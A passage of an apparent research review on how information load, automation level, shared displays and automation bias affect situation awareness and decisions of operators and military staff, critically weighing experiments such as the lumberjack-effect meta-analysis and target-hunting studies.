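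The participants were not faster with more reports. They took an average of 19.05 seconds from the first report to the capture with one report, 21.10 with five and 21.14 with nine. The differences were not statistically significant (p = .62), and the 2-second gap is small compared with the standard deviations of about 10 seconds.

The researchers also wrote a program, called an ideal observer, to play the game with the same reports at the same moments. It sent the nearest unit to the first square reported, recalculated the most likely square after each new report, and redirected the unit once the reports proved that the target was elsewhere. If the unit found nothing, the program tried the remaining possible squares in turn. It captured targets much faster with five reports than with one, and there were signs of diminishing returns between five and nine.

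The program's results show that the extra reports contained useful information, but on average this information did not make participants faster.

This result does not prove that the extra reports did harm. Chance could easily explain the slower times, and an experiment with 24 people can miss a modest harm or benefit. The researchers measured speed but not situation awareness or workload, and asked about awareness only in a second experiment with pairs of players. Participants with nine reports may have known more about where the targets were without acting any sooner. The researchers also gave the program's improvement in standardised scores, which do not show how many seconds a perfect operator would have saved. The saving may have been small, because a unit that found an empty square could check the next one in 3 seconds, so acting on a single doubtful report wasted little time.

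The researchers suggest that people had reached the limit of what they could combine. But participants may also have lacked the time to read everything, or have sent a unit after reading the first report and moved on to the next target. The capture times don't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters for design. Software that combines reports would help people who couldn't combine any more themselves. It would help people who lacked time only if they read its answer instead of the reports, and people who had sensibly stopped reading might not need it.

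### Predictions from more facts

In many other experiments, people receive a set of facts, called cues, and make a prediction without directing anything. In *The effect of information load on decision makers' cue utilization levels*, Chewning and Harrell (1990) asked people to judge whether firms were heading for financial trouble, using four, six or eight cues. About a third of the participants showed signs of overload, leaving some cues unused and making less consistent judgements. *Information overload research in accounting* (Hartmann and Weißenberger, 2023), a review of 57 articles, reports that this group used significantly fewer cues when the number available rose from six to eight, and did not realise it. The other participants used more cues at each step.

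Using fewer cues is not necessarily a mistake. Chewning and Harrell used hypothetical firms because they needed cues that were unrelated to one another to estimate which ones influenced a person, and real firms' accounts don't provide such cues. They therefore had no actual bankruptcies to check the answers against. Someone who became less consistent probably began to judge worse, but the experiment could not confirm this.

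Goldsberry (1983), in *In Search of the Components of Task Induced Judgment Decrements*, had 24 psychology students rate fictional applicants for a secretarial job from three, four or five skill scores. The correct rating was a weighted sum of those scores. Half the students knew the exact weights, and the rest knew only which skills mattered most. Accuracy fell as the number of skills rose, and knowing the exact weights did not appear to improve it.

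Goldsberry split accuracy into two parts:

achievement = knowledge × control.

Achievement is the correlation between a student's ratings and the correct ones. Knowledge is how closely the rule implied by the student's ratings matches the correct rule, and control is how consistently students apply their own rule. With knowledge of 0.95 and control of 0.80, for example, achievement is 0.76. That student knows the correct rule almost perfectly but still rates many applicants wrongly because they apply it inconsistently. An officer could likewise know what makes a target urgent and still rank twenty targets badly.

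This result is hard to apply to a command post because the extra scores did not reduce anyone's uncertainty. Students had everything that determined the correct answer whether they saw three skills or five, so the extra scores only made the sum harder. The experiment therefore measured the difficulty of combining more facts, but not the benefit of having them. In a command post, a fourth fact about six vehicles near a river, such as the bridging equipment on two of them, might change the whole assessment.

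In an experiment with 100 auditors, *The effect of information selection, information processing and task complexity* found that people's ability to process information limited their accuracy in the groups with higher loads. Professional experience made up for some weaknesses in choosing information but not for those in processing it. If the same holds for military staff, a veteran operations officer would be better than a novice at choosing which reports to open, but no better at combining the information from many reports.

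The strongest evidence of harm comes from pooling experiments. In *Information dimension, information overload and decision quality*, Hwang, Lin and Lin combined 31 experiments on predicting bankruptcy. Decisions got worse both when people received more kinds of information and when they received more of the same kind. A pooled analysis can detect effects that a single study with a few dozen people would miss, so this finding counts for more than any one null result. However, the experiments covered only one kind of judgement, made from financial figures that do not change while the person is reading.

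### When another number helped

Some additions clearly improve decisions. In one well-studied game the participant runs a road maintenance company and decides each night whether to salt the roads. In the version that *Understanding clinical and non-clinical decisions under uncertainty* describes, salting costs $1,000, and leaving the roads untreated costs $6,000 if the temperature drops below freezing. If p is the probability of freezing, salting pays when

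p × 6,000 > 1,000,

or when p is above about 17 per cent. A forecast low of 1 °C leaves the player guessing at p. A forecast that adds "30 per cent chance of freezing" settles the matter.

In a similar game with 30 nights, Roulston et al. (2006) found that players made better decisions with uncertainty estimates than without them. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* reports that estimates helped again in three later experiments with 120 decisions each. The benefit does not seem to require much education. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021), a review from a laboratory that ran many of these studies, found it among people with a high school education or less as well as among graduates.

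Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn (2009) gave some players only the expected temperature. Others also got the probability of freezing, or either the lower end or both ends of a range that had an 80 per cent chance of containing the true temperature. A final group could ask for any or all of these extras. Uncertainty information made decisions more economically rational, but the group that could choose did worse than the other groups given uncertainty information. Most players in that group requested several kinds, although many requested fewer as they learned which were useful. This looks like overload, but these players also had to decide every night what to request, so the groups differed in more than the amount of information.

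*Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* describes an experiment closer to command and control, in which Greis and colleagues (2018) gave people conflicting sensor readings. People who saw a single value from each sensor tended to take a simple average, while those who also saw how uncertain each value was gave more weight to the reliable sensors. Suppose one sensor puts a column of vehicles 2 kilometres from a river, with a typical error of 1 kilometre, and another puts it at 6 kilometres, with a typical error of 3. The simple average is 4 kilometres. If the errors are independent, the best estimate weights each reading by one over the square of its error, which gives 2.4 kilometres. An officer who knew only the two positions would have no reason to prefer 2.4 kilometres to the simple average.

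The helpful additions were short and either answered the question at hand or showed people how far to trust information they already had. A fifth approximate sighting does neither directly, because the operator still has to combine it with the other four. The participants in these games also had little else to do. In the frigate experiment described earlier, an accurate log of changes helped people whose only task was to spot changes but hindered those who were also defending the ship.

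### The inverted U

Hartmann and Weißenberger trace the inverted U, the idea that more information helps up to a point and then hurts, to psychological work of the 1960s. In an experiment by Streufert and Schroder (1965), groups played a tactical game about invading an island while the number of incoming facts varied. As the load increased, the number of "integrations", or decisions that built on another decision, first rose and then fell.

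The original curve therefore described how connected the decisions were, not how good they were. A staff could build a closely linked plan on a false report. Streufert and Streufert, in *Effects of Load Stressors on Performance in a Multidimensional Visual-Motor Task*, also state the theory in terms of how people distinguish and integrate information. Later writers often apply the curve to correctness, which needs separate evidence.

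The results on accuracy that Hartmann and Weißenberger collected do not follow one shape. The table counts them by what changed.

| What increased | More accurate | Less accurate | Rose, then fell | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant cues | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cues of unspecified kind | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Redundant cues | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Irrelevant cues | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Detail, by splitting up totals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

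Only 3 of the 22 results form an inverted U. This count gives large and small studies equal weight, and a study that tests only two levels of information cannot detect a curve that rises and then falls. Hartmann and Weißenberger conclude that accuracy is likely to drop beyond some threshold, though they rate the link as only "rather negative". They are more confident that extra cues slow decisions and that people use a smaller proportion of the cues they get.

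Hirsch and Volnhals produced one of the three curves with a task that participants could not solve perfectly until they received the additional cues, so the design made some initial improvement almost certain. Impink and colleagues (2021) provide better support from the records of professional financial analysts doing their own jobs. As new regulation increased the amount that companies disclosed, the analysts' forecasts became more accurate and then less accurate, and beyond a threshold they also took longer to produce. But nobody assigned the disclosures at random, so something else about the companies that disclosed more may have made them harder to forecast.

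The target-hunting times do not form an inverted U either. If anything, people were fastest with a single report. Because the experiment tested only three levels, the peak might lie at one report, at two or three, or outside the range. Performance must peak somewhere, though, because with no reports participants would have had to search 196 squares blindly, and with a thousand reports per target they would still be reading long after they could have caught the target.

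An inverted U is therefore almost inevitable if the range is wide enough, so the claim is useful only when it predicts where the peak will be. The experiments don't give a number that applies across tasks. Goldsberry's students were less accurate with four or five cues than with three, while most of Chewning and Harrell's participants were still using more cues at eight. The inverted U therefore doesn't justify limiting every display to seven items.

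### What counts as more

The disagreement comes partly from treating all added information alike. A cue is relevant if it helps predict the outcome and redundant if it largely repeats another cue, and it can be both. Irrelevant cues can only take up time and attention, so adding even the first one should do harm. The effect of redundant cues is harder to predict, because repetition can help people catch a misreading but can also inflate their confidence. Handzic cites an experiment in which redundant information made people substantially more confident in their forecasts of company earnings.

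All nine reports in the target-hunting task were relevant, but the last four were almost redundant for a reader who combined the reports perfectly, because they raised the chance of picking the right square only from 98 to 99.9 per cent. The second and third reports would still have been valuable to a participant who had read only one. Redundancy depends on what the reader has already taken in, so software cannot measure it simply by counting duplicates.

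The targets also never moved, so later reports could only refine an earlier answer. In a command post, the latest report on a moving column may matter most. The task is therefore a poor guide to how many updates an operator should get about something that changes.

None of these judgement or target-hunting experiments used military staff under operational pressure, and none varied the number of alerts or recommendations from an AI system. Trained officers might make better use of nine reports than the laboratory's employees did, especially when the reports fit a familiar pattern. They might also do worse, because the reports they receive rarely come in one format with a stated accuracy. Participants in the target-hunting task knew that each report had a 50 per cent chance of being right and that a wrong one was off by a single square. An officer who receives nine AI outputs about one vehicle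 may not know how often they are wrong, or whether all nine came from the same camera.

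## Experiments that vary how much the machine does

Software can combine nine reports about a target when an operator has no time to do so, and it can also recommend which unit to send. This might solve the overload problem but leave the operator knowing less about the target than someone who had worked through the reports. To find out, experimenters keep a task the same and change how much of it the machine does. Many then make the machine fail and see how well people manage without it.

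### A navigation aid that stopped working

Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and varied how much an expert system, software that bases its recommendations on stored rules, helped them. Some participants made every choice unaided. Some received advice from the system, others only had to approve or veto its choice, and in the fully automated condition the system decided by itself. The system then broke down, and everyone had to choose without it.

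After the system broke down, participants who had depended on it took longer to decide, and slower decisions were associated with lower SA. Participants with automation knew the basic facts (level 1 SA) about as well as those who worked unaided, but they understood less of what the facts meant (level 2, comprehension). Their comprehension fell less when they kept more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that participants received information passively instead of processing it. Automation did not significantly change how participants rated their workload.

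The experiment does not prove that low SA caused the slow decisions. People who have not made a choice for a while may be slow to make the next one, even if they understand the situation well. But the pattern fits delegation better than inattention, because inattentive people would have missed the facts themselves.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found a different result when 30 people did a simulated control task. They divided the work into watching the displays, thinking of options, selecting one and carrying it out, and varied whether a person, the machine or both did each part. When the machine selected the option, participants had lower workload and higher SA, though performance improved only slightly. When people and the machine thought of options together, performance was worse than when either did so alone.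 Planning tools that add their own COAs to the staff's may cause the same problem.

### Eighteen experiments pooled

More automation usually helps people while it works but leaves them less able to cope when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain this lumberjack effect with an analogy from logging: "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". The evidence for it is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of the group published with another researcher in 2014.

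Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree depends on which stage of the work the machine takes over (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying it out) and on how much it does within that stage. Software that offers an officer several courses of action has a lower degree of automation than software that carries one out unless the officer objects. A detector that draws a box round a vehicle has a lower degree than a system that also recommends a strike.

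The researchers could rank machines in this way but could not measure the distance between them. For each experiment they therefore ranked the machines by degree of automation, ranked the results, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Results that did not differ significantly counted as ties. Suppose that an experiment compares three machines and that only the most automated one makes people significantly faster. Two of the three possible pairs then fit the expected order and one is a tie. With the usual correction for ties,

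τ = 2/√(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82.

The table gives the average τ across experiments. A positive value means that the outcome rose with more automation.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | < .001 |
| Performance after the machine failed | 9 | −0.34 | .03 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | .049 |

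The benefit for routine work is clear, but the loss of SA is much less certain. Five of the 11 experiments found a loss, four found no effect, and two found a gain. The test was also one-tailed, so it could detect only a loss. A two-tailed test, which allows for a change in either direction, would give a p of about .10.

An experiment with two machines can score only 1, 0 or −1, so a slight loss of SA counts as much as a severe one. A real loss counts as no loss if the experiment was too small to detect it. The averages therefore show how consistently SA fell, but not by how much.

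The SA scores also come from different kinds of evidence: SAGAT probes, self-ratings such as SART, and counts of mistakes such as following wrong advice from the machine. Treating a mistake as proof of low SA is the circular reasoning that critics of the concept object to.

### From information to decisions

The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared a machine that only helped people assess the situation with one that also helped them choose what to do. In these six, the average τ for routine performance was 0.68. For performance after a failure, it was −0.90, compared with −0.34 in the full set.

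One explanation is that people remember information better when they have worked it out themselves than when someone has told them, which psychologists call the generation effect. An officer who chooses a weapon to use against bridging vehicles has to consider the range, the time available and the position of the friendly battalion. If the software then fails, that officer still knows these things, while an officer who approved a recommendation may have to start from the beginning.

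Recommendations are also harder to check than factual claims, such as a report that a vehicle carries bridging equipment. The choice between striking that vehicle and moving the battalion depends on how the commander weighs ammunition, time and risk to the troops. Software can have all its facts right and still recommend something the commander would reject, and the staff can notice this only if they know what the software gave most weight to.

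The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure. Largely the same people ran both, including two who also worked on the meta-analysis.

Separate support comes from a simulator experiment in which commercial pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001). A status display showed where ice was forming, and a command display showed what to do about it. Accurate displays improved the pilots' performance. But the pilots also showed automation bias despite their professional training, doing worse with an inaccurate display than with no display at all, especially when it was the command display.

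Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave 20 experienced air traffic controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, the controllers did better with it than without it. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse with it, but chance could explain that difference (p = .14). The aid's weaker effect is consistent with the idea that decision aids are riskier than aids like this one, which only supply information.

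A loss after failures does not make an aid a bad bargain. Suppose that officers choose well in 80 per cent of cases without an aid, in 90 per cent with a correct one, and in 50 per cent when the aid is wrong. If the aid is wrong in a proportion p of cases, it improves decisions overall when

(1 − p) × 10 > p × 30,

or when p is below 25 per cent. If the loss in those cases does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the limit falls to about 3 per cent. These figures are invented, and a command post may not know p for its own software, particularly against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

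### Professional crews

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 pooled experiments did not use students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. The scores for these four are mostly zero. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the predictions may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but that there is little evidence for them in complex work.

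Jamieson and Skraaning's argument relies on treating a zero as evidence of no effect, when it only means that no difference was significant. One of the four experiments had six participants. Another had three people at each degree of automation and came close to finding that high automation made performance worse (p = .07). Their table also omits how Sarter and Schroeder's pilots did when the displays were wrong, which is the result most favourable to the lumberjack effect.

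Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), is a stronger challenge. Eight licensed crews of three followed procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, using paper-like manual procedures or software that did more and more of the procedure for them. In every scenario a valve failed to close. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and workload and handling of the fault did not change significantly.

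Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. The software never failed, and it was still helping the crews when they had to deal with a faulty valve. They think a working aid might well help people manage a fault in the plant better. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether automation improved routine performance while harming other outcomes.

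The objection about the valve is only partly convincing for command and control. Surprises in war usually come from the enemy, and a staff whose software is working when the enemy appears is in much the same position as the nuclear crews. The experiment is some reason to think that automation will not hurt such a staff, but it is not evidence about what happens when the detector misses the vehicles.

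The objection about SA is stronger. After each scenario, the researchers asked operators which of eight plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews had also had time by then to work out what was wrong. The higher scores may therefore be weak evidence of what anyone knew when the valve stuck.

Jamieson and Skraaning's slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) show that operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased, even though their SA rose. The effect on reported difficulty was statistically stronger than the rise in SA (p = .05). Wickens and colleagues want these ratings to be taken more seriously. The ratings suggest that experienced operators felt less able to step in, though they do not prove a loss of SA.

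Small samples also weaken the evidence on both sides. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. The experiment could therefore have failed to detect that automation made the crews noticeably worse at handling the fault. Jamieson and Skraaning have answered that null results from realistic settings are still informative, because the effects there may be too small to matter. The crews also faced a stuck valve four times, and people usually detect a second failure better than the first, so the experiment probably understates the effect of a rare surprise.

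The slides describe three other studies. In a French simulator in 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on SA, workload or performance after a failure. However, most participants were engineers who worked alone, and they did not have to use the software. In 2009, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power while crews stood by to help. The researchers flagged 17 probable cases of a crew being out of the loop, but after experts examined these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

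The third study, from 1998, raises doubts about the idea of a degree of automation. The researchers tried to rank six realistic scenarios by how automated they were, using records of what the plant's controllers, protections and automatic programs did. Almost any order was possible, depending on whether they counted how often these devices acted, how long they acted, or how much the operators did in their place. A system like Maven would be just as hard to place on one scale, because it detects objects, ranks weapons and drafts text, and each user relies on a different mix of these functions.

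The lumberjack effect is therefore reasonably well supported for students doing tasks they have just learned, but largely untested for professional crews. Wickens and colleagues call it an open question whether the effect applies in real work settings.

### Assistants for staff work

Few of these experiments involved anything like a military staff. An early exception is *The Impact of Automated Cognitive Assistants on Situational Awareness*, in which Fischer tested software called the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had commissioned PAL to work with the Command Post of the Future, a map and collaboration system that the US Army introduced in 2004. PAL was meant to take over repetitive tasks and help staff manage and share information.

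Twelve officers formed two teams, each representing the staff of a brigade. Every officer did one trial with PAL and one without it. Fischer measured SA with self-ratings and quizzes about the situation. The officers rated their SA somewhat higher with PAL, a difference that just missed significance (p = .057). They averaged 67.0 on the quizzes with PAL and 59.2 without it, and they submitted their work in 9 minutes 13 seconds with PAL and 10 minutes without it. These two differences were not significant, and neither was a small improvement in the quality of the work.

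All these results favour PAL, and a gain of almost 8 points on a quiz would be worth having. But members of a team share information, so 12 officers in two teams provide less independent evidence than 12 people working alone. The officers rated the software's decision support higher in their second trial than in their first, whichever version they used, so familiarity mattered as well. The results don't show how the officers would have coped if PAL had left out an important report.

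Language models can do far more than PAL, but Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) have so far tested one only on its own, without analysts using it. Their system runs offline on a laptop and uses Brazilian Air Force manuals to answer questions, citing the passages it draws on. Four image analysts took a ten-question test with the manual in front of them, and the system took the same test separately. The analysts took an average of 26.5 minutes, and three got all ten right while the fourth got eight. The system got eight right in 7.1 minutes.

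The time saving depended on asking the system for only the letter of each answer. When it also had to justify its answers in a few lines, it took 20.3 minutes and still got eight right. An analyst who wanted to check its reasoning would also have to read the justifications, which could use up most of the 6 minutes saved.

Analysts who accepted every answer from the system would get 8 right, down from an average of 9.5. To do as well as before, they would have to catch three-quarters of the system's errors without rejecting any correct answers. The pilot did not test for automation bias, so it is unknown whether they would do so.

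Dantas and colleagues measured workload but not SA, and only while the analysts wrote a target report by hand. Mental demand averaged 6.0 out of 7, which shows that the manual task is demanding but not whether the system makes it less so. In the next phase, the same analysts will write a report with the system's help, and the researchers will measure workload, usability, trust and willingness to use the system. As described, this phase includes no SA probes and no deliberate errors for the analysts to find.

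### What people do with the effort they save

Eight of the pooled experiments scored both workload and SA. In four, workload fell with more automation, and in three of those SA fell too. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, SA fell while workload stayed the same. Neither changed in two others, and in the eighth, Endsley and Kaber's, SA rose. Lower workload therefore does not by itself improve SA, at least in small experiments that mostly used students.

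Automation might improve situation awareness if people spent the effort it saves on understanding the situation, but they don't always. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), twelve professional pilots had to keep a simulated aircraft on track, monitor a display and attack targets. They did the targeting by hand, with a computer that found and identified the target but left the weapon release to them, or with a computer that did all the targeting. The pilots tracked worst when they did the targeting by hand, so automation freed some of their attention. But they responded faster on the monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation, although full automation left them less to do. Perhaps having to decide on each weapon release kept them alert. The experiment measured performance rather than situation awareness.

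The armoured-vehicle experiment by Pei and colleagues is harder to interpret. Participants had a higher SAGAT score when ammunition was selected and loaded automatically (83.3 against 73.3), but the difference was not significant, and SART scores were almost identical. Pei and colleagues nevertheless report in the abstract that SA was lower at high automation, apparently because participants' pupils and eyelid openings were smaller, which they took as a sign of laxness. The same signs could mean that participants had an easier job and still knew what was going on. The SAGAT probes are better evidence, and they do not support a loss of SA.

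Automation is most likely to improve SA when it removes work from which the operator learns little, such as copying positions from one screen to another or loading ammunition. Software that infers what enemy vehicles are doing and recommends a response takes over the thinking that produces levels 2 and 3 of SA. An officer still has to do some of that thinking to be ready for a failure, so the software saves less work. This pattern does not always hold. Endsley and Kaber's participants knew more when the machine did the selecting, perhaps because they had more time to watch the situation.

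The operator also has to keep the time the machine saves. If a command uses that time to cut staff or process more targets, each officer's workload may return to its previous level, while the machine still does the part of the work that used to keep the officer informed.

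## Experiments with pairs and crews

A command post receives more reports than one person can read, so its staff divide them up. The intelligence officer works through the sightings, the operations officer moves the units, and each relies on the other for what they have not read. This gives each person less to read, but it also allows a failure that someone working alone cannot have, in which one officer knows something that another needs to know. For example, the intelligence officer may know that two of the six vehicles carry bridging equipment while the operations officer, who has to decide whether to move the battalion, does not.

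The easiest way to prevent this with modern software is to show everyone everything. Researchers disagree about whether that helps, partly because they disagree about what it means for a team to be aware of something.

### Shared and distributed awareness

Endsley defined team SA in 1995 as the degree to which every member has the SA that their job requires. Shared SA covers only the SA requirements that members' jobs have in common. Bolstad and Endsley (1998), in *Information Dissonance, Shared Mental Models and Shared Displays*, draw it as the overlap between circles that each represent what one member needs to know. Both officers need to know where the vehicles are and what they are probably doing, so their answers should match. Only the operations officer needs to know how much fuel the friendly units have.

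*Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997) describes a model in which shared SA depends on four things. Team members have to know what information their colleagues need, including conclusions and forecasts, which they can't see on each other's screens. They need a way to pass it on, such as speech or a common display. They have to interpret it the same way, which is easier if they understand each other's jobs (a shared mental model). They also need habits such as questioning assumptions and checking for conflicting information.

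Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, start instead from the whole system of people and equipment. In their example, a handheld meter shows that toxic gas has passed a threshold, and the fire-fighter carrying it decides to leave the building. The incident commander, who never reads the meter, sees the fire-fighter pause in a doorway, concludes that the gas is dangerous, and orders the crew back to their vehicles. Each participant knows something different, and the right decision follows because what they know fits together and reaches the right person in time.

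Stanton and colleagues describe situation awareness (SA) as distributed, and they count a meter as having awareness, at least in the sense that it contains relevant information. That is an odd use of the word, but their argument doesn't depend on it. A team can use a fact held in an instrument or a colleague's head if somebody knows where to look, and one member can make up for what another has missed.

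The two accounts imply opposite design choices. If a team does well because its members hold the same picture, a commander should show everyone that picture and worry when two officers describe the situation differently. But if the team does well because knowledge reaches whoever needs it, most of the picture distracts most people in the room, and two officers with different jobs may properly describe the situation differently.

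Read strictly, Endsley's account of team awareness and that of Stanton and colleagues are closer than they may appear. Endsley expects team members to share the same picture only where their jobs overlap, and Stanton and colleagues accept that awareness overlaps for brief periods. They still disagree about how much overlap a team needs and for how long.

Team situation awareness is hard to measure. Stanton and colleagues sat behind officers in a simulated frigate operations room and recorded their speech, gestures and written notes. Two of the warfare officers could each use 20 external radio circuits. The researchers used these records to map the links between tasks and between the kinds of information the officers needed. Such a map shows where information went, but not whether the recipient understood it. *Measuring team situation awareness in decentralized command and control environments*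 raises the possibility that a team's awareness emerges from its members' interaction. If so, testing each member separately would miss it, and researchers would have to test whether the team as a whole responds to a change. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, concluded in 2000 that there was no generally accepted objective measure of situation awareness for individuals or groups, and little evidence about teams whose members work in different places.

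Sorensen, in *Distributed Situation Awareness*, found that distributed SA correlated strongly with good task performance. The more effective teams also communicated more, and in a different pattern. But good performance may be the cause rather than the result, because a team that is doing well has more worth saying. Experiments that change what team members can see are better evidence of cause.

### Both partners see everything

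The researchers who ran the target-hunting task with single players also ran it with 28 pairs of volunteers from a university subject pool. One partner, the intelligence officer, read the incoming reports and put target icons on a map. The other, the operations officer, saw those icons and sent units to capture the targets. The partners sat in separate rooms and could type messages to each other.

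The researchers randomly assigned each pair to one of two display setups. In one, only the intelligence officer saw the reports, and only the operations officer saw the messages about unit movements and captures. In the other, both partners saw all the reports and messages.

Sharing displays had no significant effect on how fast the pairs captured targets. But partners with shared displays rated their own SA lower than partners without them (3.04 against 3.32 on a four-point scale, p = .006) and trusted each other less (3.42 against 3.76 out of 4, p = .02). They also seemed to type less to each other, about 18 words a round against 31, though chance could explain that difference.

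The researchers suspect that people who can see their partner's raw material start to second-guess the partner. They compared when the intelligence officer passed on a target's location with when the operations officer first sent a unit after it. An operations officer who moved first was also doing the partner's job. This was no more common on average with shared displays, but the timing varied much more within some pairs. Captures were slower in the rounds where it varied most. Perhaps taking over the partner's job sped up a few captures and delayed many others. Operations officers may also have stepped in because the intelligence officer was already struggling.

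The lower SA scores are weaker evidence than they appear because they are MARS self-ratings, and the players were not asked questions with known answers. Half of all the reports in this task were wrong. An operations officer with a limited display saw only an icon, while one with a shared display also saw the contradictory reports behind it and had good reason to feel less sure. The lower rating may therefore have been more accurate. MARS also includes a rating of the mental effort needed to understand the situation, so part of the drop may reflect extra effort.

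The significance tests also treated the 56 players as independent, though they worked in pairs. In the worst case, where partners always gave identical ratings, p would rise from .006 to about .06 for SA and from .02 to about .09 for trust. The correct values probably lie between the reported and worst-case figures. Despite these problems, the results support a modest finding that showing each partner everything the other had gave them no measurable advantage in speed, and that they liked it less.

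### False labels

The same experiment varied what players were told about the reliability of their two sources. One source was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The display labelled them correctly in one round, swapped the labels in another and gave no labels in a third. Captures took an average of 11.20 seconds with true labels, 13.24 with none and 16.97 with false ones. Players were significantly slower with false labels than in either of the other rounds, but the difference between true labels and none was not significant.

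True labels may have added little because players could work out which source to believe. Each source reported twice on every target. If errors were equally likely in all four directions, the good source gave the same square both times in about 81 per cent of cases and the bad one in about 21 per cent. Players could therefore identify the bad source by noticing that its two reports disagreed more often. With false labels, they had to notice this and then trust it over the labels.

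Self-rated SA was also lower with false labels than with true ones (3.04 against 3.33), so players had some sense that things were going badly. But they had watched their units return with nothing, and a staff that acts on an AI system's confidence scores often gets such feedback days later or not at all. If those scores came from tests on different terrain, the staff would be in the same position as the players with false labels and might not find out.

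### Part of a partner's screen

Bolstad and Endsley's 1998 experiment used a different game. In each of 16 pairs, an intelligence officer identified approaching aircraft from three unreliable sensors, and an air commander asked for identifications and shot down enemy aircraft. In half the pairs, the partners read each other's job descriptions and planned a joint strategy. Every pair did five ten-minute trials in which the partners could see each other's screens and five with a barrier between them. Some pairs had the barrier first, and others had it second.

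Pairs who knew each other's jobs did better, collecting about 150 penalty points a trial compared with 218 for pairs who did not. Intelligence officers were slower to identify aircraft when they could see the commander's screen, which left the commander less time to act. But they were fastest after seeing that screen in the first half and then losing it. Practice alone does not explain this, because pairs who got the screens in the second half had practised just as long. Bolstad and Endsley think that people learned from the screens what their partners needed, after which the screens were mostly a distraction.

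Bolstad and Endsley (1999), in *The Effects of Task Load and Shared Displays on Team Situation Awareness*, followed this up with 18 pairs. Six pairs had no view of the partner's display, six had a full view, and six had an abstracted display showing only the critical items from the partner's screen, chosen by analysing what the two jobs had in common. The screen showed up to three, six or nine aircraft at once. With three, the kind of display made no difference. With six or nine, penalties were lowest with the abstracted display and highest with the full one.

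Only six pairs used each display, and both experiments measured points and times rather than what participants knew. The results are still notable because a co-author of both experiments was the leading advocate of shared SA. Her results support showing people only the overlap, which Stanton and colleagues could also accept.

Sharing information between consoles can also help teams. In *Team Performance in a Simulated Maritime Control Room*, Michailovs, Pond and colleagues (2019) had 16 teams of six novices work out the position, course and speed of vessels around them. Half the teams had consoles that shared information through displays designed from an analysis of the tasks. In the other teams, operators had to tell each other some of this information aloud. Teams with the integrated consoles had lower workload and better SA, found solutions faster and built a more accurate picture. Banks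 and McKeran also found that pairs running a simulated process plant handled faults better with shared displays, if the displays saved them from having to question each other.

The situation awareness result from the control room is stronger evidence than the MARS ratings because it comes from SPAM probes. Operators can look up the answers to these probes, so some of the gain may only mean that the answers were now on their own screens, which is still useful in a working control room.

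The effect of sharing seems to depend on what teams lacked without it. In the target-hunting pairs, the operations officer already received the icon on the map, which was what mattered, so sharing added only the raw reports behind it. In the maritime control room, operators with less integrated consoles had to ask for information they needed. This suggests that sharing helps when it saves people from having to ask for information and hinders them when it gives them more to read. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain most of the results so far, including why the abstracted display helped only when the pairs were busy.

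### A second person as a check on the machine

Shared displays have another possible benefit. If two officers see the same AI output, one may catch an error that the other misses. Suppose each misses a fraction p of the machine's errors. If they miss them independently, both miss p², so two officers who each miss half would together miss only a quarter. If their lapses have a correlation of r, the fraction that both miss is

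p² + r × p × (1 − p).

With p at 50 per cent and r at 0.8, the second officer reduces the missed errors only from 50 to 45 per cent.

Experiments on automation bias suggest that this correlation can be high. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared students working alone with students in pairs. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the automation failed to report and to follow a wrong instruction that other instruments contradicted. Training about automation bias reduced the wrong actions but not the omissions.

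In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues repeated the comparison with professional pilots. Two-pilot crews showed the same bias as pilots flying alone. Neither training about the bias nor display prompts to verify the information shown reduced it. After a false warning of an engine fire, crew members remembered signs of a fire that had never appeared, as solo pilots had in earlier work. Such false memories are another reason to distrust self-rated SA.

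The experiments don't show why the second pilot failed to help. Each pilot may have expected the other to check, the junior pilot may have deferred to the captain, or the display they shared may have misled both. If the shared display was the reason, giving two officers the same AI picture removes much of the benefit of having a second officer. The officer who checks would do better with other evidence, such as the video without the detector's boxes.

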